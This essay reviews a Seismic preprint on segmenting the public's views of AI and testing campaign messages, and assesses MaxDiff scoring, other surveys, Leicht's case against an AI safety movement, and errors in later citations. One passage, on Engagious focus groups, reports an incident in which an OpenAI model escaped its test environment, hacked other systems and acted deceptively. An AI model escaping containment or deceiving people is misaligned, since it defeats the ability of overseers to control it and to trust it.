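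A scandal of the predicted kind came about six weeks later, when news of Adam Raine's suicide broke. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches about AI and suicide jumped, and that searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose with them. This is evidence that a story about a child can turn attention towards policy. Searches about AI and suicide had also peaked after two earlier suicides, of a Belgian man and of the Florida teenager Sewell Setzer, but interest in regulation had not risen comparably. Search data can't show whether the people searching belonged to the AI publics or did anything afterwards.

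Protests about AI safety have stayed small. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 300 people attended a protest that its organisers called a major step forward. By comparison, one in a thousand of the 51.4 million Urbanites and Guardians would be about 51,000 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only limited numbers for now. Researchers at Social Change Lab are more hopeful, arguing in a report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that social movements may suit an issue as fast-moving and unpredictable as AI.

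The same forum post describes a petition against a planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing is easier than marching, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the petition succeeded without a national scandal. Its supporters were probably united more by where they lived than by their attitudes to AI, so Seismic could not have identified them with its fifteen sliders.

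To test Volten's forecast properly, Seismic would have needed to survey the same respondents again after the Raine story, ask what they had done about AI, and compare the five AI publics with the other fifteen segments.

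## The message test, and how others cited the research

The segments help a campaign decide whom to approach, and Trippenbach and colleagues also advise on what to say. They recommend starting with proximate harms, those close to daily life, such as lost jobs or harm to children. They advise against opening with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Seismic ran the message test to check this advice.

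### Why start with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues point to campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns as evidence that raising an issue's salience can change policy. They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with measurably affecting policy since 1945.

In their view, warnings about extinction have not created that kind of pressure. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the time, but at a very low level. The preprint offers three psychological reasons:

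- People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own improvement feels unrealistic.
- They engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that it applies to AI. Their own example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also casts doubt on the point about death. The film influenced opinion and policy even though it showed people dying in huge numbers. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of the Second World War. If so, the main problem for warnings about AI is the lack of a precedent, which a serious accident could provide.

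Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and children could help reduce the risk of catastrophe because a narrow scandal can lead to broad rules. A government responding to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into "the environment" as a single political cause. But they accept that the pressure could fade after a token measure such as parental controls, or provoke a counter-campaign by the industry. Campaigners would have to keep linking each scandal to the need for structural rules.

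*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example of a law growing in this way. After the death of Molly Russell, her father campaigned about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than such material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But even the extended law mainly protects users from what they see and do online, which is very different from testing powerful models for catastrophic risks.

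California is a closer test. In 2025, the state passed one law on companion chatbots and another that makes the leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This looks like the predicted pathway, but concern about children may have had little to do with the second law, because the state was already considering such rules before the news about Adam Raine. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill on advanced AI in 2024.

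### How the message test worked

The 1,063 respondents compared messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length. Seismic wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The message test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling item from small sets. Each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). The method prevents people from giving everything top marks, which is a common problem with rating scales.

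The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,540 times across the sample. If people picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.17. Trippenbach and colleagues do not give their formula, but this one fits their explanation that an average of zero means people picked messages as best and worst almost equally often.

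Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some must fall below zero however persuasive they are. The scores could be the same whether every respondent was ready to sign a petition after reading any of the messages or nobody was. A campaign can use MaxDiff to choose which messages to try first, but not to find out whether any of them moves people to act.

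### Jobs first, extinction last

Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest:

| Theme | Result in the whole sample | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | highest | especially strong among over-65s with adult children |
| Children | high, with little difference between the three messages | strong among the same over-65s and among women; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | modest | mainly Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
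| Inequality | more often picked as least persuasive | strongest response at ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | more often picked as least persuasive | more attention at ages 35–44 |
| Existential risk | lowest | worst or second-worst in most groups, fourth at ages 18–24 |

Existential risk was a weak theme in general, but 18–24-year-olds preferred it to two of the others. This contradicts the preprint's abstract, which calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

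The ranking also doesn't clearly separate everyday harms from catastrophes. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Few Americans have personal experience of such weapons, while mental health is one of the proximate harms that the preprint recommends as a theme. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current security fears raised the score for weapons. If so, a distant danger can compete with everyday ones when it is in the news.

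Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, with the line "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. The existential risk messages might have included one with equally unlucky wording, or lacked a good one. If messages on the same theme typically differ by 0.15 points, an average of three is uncertain by about 0.15 / √3 ≈ 0.09 points, however many people are interviewed.

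An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. In this invented example, the message with the lower score has twice as many of them:

| | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 15% | 10% | +0.05 |
| Message B | 30% | 45% | −0.15 |

Seismic wants to mobilise only some groups, so message B might serve it better. The share of "most compelling" picks would be more useful for that purpose than the average, especially within the AI publics. The preprint breaks the results down by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by segment.

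### From concern to action

An experiment can test mobilisation more directly by giving different messages to random groups and comparing what people do next. The research group Social Change Lab proposed one in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal that describes a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation. The group planned to measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions.

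The lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction was also the weakest theme in Seismic's message test, which used a different method in a different country. The matching results are the best evidence for the preprint's advice on extinction.

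The trial gives less support to the themes that Seismic recommends. The environment came first but was not among Seismic's six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend "Children & Relationships" as a single theme, but their test covered only children, and relationships did poorly in Britain. Jobs also came well behind the environment. This may be because, as in Seismic's own focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw this as a political issue.

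More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure is for all participants, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. An index score of 14 against 100 also doesn't mean that one-seventh as many people would act.

Concern about extinction is nevertheless widespread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This is compatible with the message test, because someone can be very worried about both extinction and jobs and still pick the message about jobs every time.

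People can also worry about AI without considering it a priority. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reported that AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in a MaxDiff exercise in March 2026, although it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) likewise found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, where AI had not become strongly polarising. They also counted signatures on real Change.org petitions, so their experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion.

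Several things can keep concerned people from acting. Telling a pollster that you are concerned takes little effort, while a protest takes up an afternoon. People are also more likely to act when they think it will help. Residents who petition against a data centre find out whether the council rejects it, while people who sign a petition about extinction risk have no way to tell whether they reduced it.

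In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. A distant danger with no obvious culprit may cause more dread than anger. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%), so a campaign on catastrophic risk might do better if it focused on the people responsible.

### Can people engage with extinction at all?

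Trippenbach and colleagues suggest in a footnote to their preprint that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk. Two later studies give reasons to doubt this.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave the talk. They compared 89 people's answers before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

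The median overstates the change because respondents chose from broad ranges such as 40–60%. The average rose by only about six points, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. But among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, so newcomers can evidently take in the argument. Still, people who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the survey didn't include a question on what they would do about the risk.

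Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to react as they listened to a script. In July, the script quoted warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

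This fits the idea that a lack of precedent was the main obstacle. It also supports opening with present harms, as the script did in both rounds. But Engagious then discussed catastrophe itself, which Trippenbach and colleagues would largely leave out of a public campaign. The comparison between rounds is imperfect because the script also changed in other ways, and the summary doesn't include the number of participants. Participants supported the proposed rules even if they did not worry about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not need to convince people of that risk.

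### Leicht's case against a movement

The researcher and writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass campaign would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht argues that a movement's supporters commit to specific demands and judge success by whether they win them, but useful demands on AI safety keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could see whether deaths fell, but there is no comparable measure of extinction risk. Leicht therefore expects other causes to take over the movement, such as hostility to big technology companies or worries about the environment.

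A deliberately built movement could also discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If campaigners had organised the opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. A protest movement's mistakes would also damage the reputation of AI safety experts.

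Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that nobody should build a movement narrowly focused on AI safety, but insist that some kind of public movement is necessary. Leicht, however, expects any successful movement to draw on jobs, inequality and other popular grievances, which is close to what Seismic proposes, and thinks this is how it would lose its direction. A foundation that uses media to create urgency is also easy to accuse of manufacturing opinion.

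The two sides disagree less about organisation. Leicht prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Seismic could support groups like this on jobs or children without trying to unite them. Transformer notes that little currently connects striking Hollywood writers, opponents of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence. Separate groups would not need a common demand, but each could be satisfied by a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. Leicht's objection is strongest here, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their pathway depends on campaigners preventing this outcome.

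### Citations and their errors

Futurion made the most direct use of the research by repeating Seismic's questions in Sweden. Elsewhere, the findings have spread through press releases, summaries and posts, some of which introduced errors.

Some of the overstatement began with Seismic. In its July 2025 press release, Volten said the data "proves that AI already is a matter of public concern". The preprint, four months later, stressed that AI had low salience. The Centre for Future Generations' website summary of Trippenbach and colleagues also repeats the claim that existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, and omits the exception for the youngest adults.

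The Digital Speaker seems to have misread net scores as percentages of respondents. Its post also says that expectations were negative for every issue except healthcare, which conflicts with respondents' optimism about biosecurity unless the post counts biosecurity as healthcare. The post presents Volten's forecast as a finding, saying that the five groups "sit one news story away from civic mobilization".

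*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that a motivating story needs a hero or a victim, but their third reason was that people engage with what they can connect to themselves. The post also credits Seismic with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But the preprint reports steady concern of around 60% in various polls, and a single survey could not have measured a fall.

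*Every recommendation has been stress-tested*, Safe to Say's page for a service that tries out messages on simulated audiences, describes the preprint as a study of 1,063 Americans that ranked messages across five segments. But the segments come from the five-country survey, and the ranking comes from the message test. This is the error most likely to mislead campaigners, because anyone relying on the description would think Seismic had shown which message works best for each of the AI publics.
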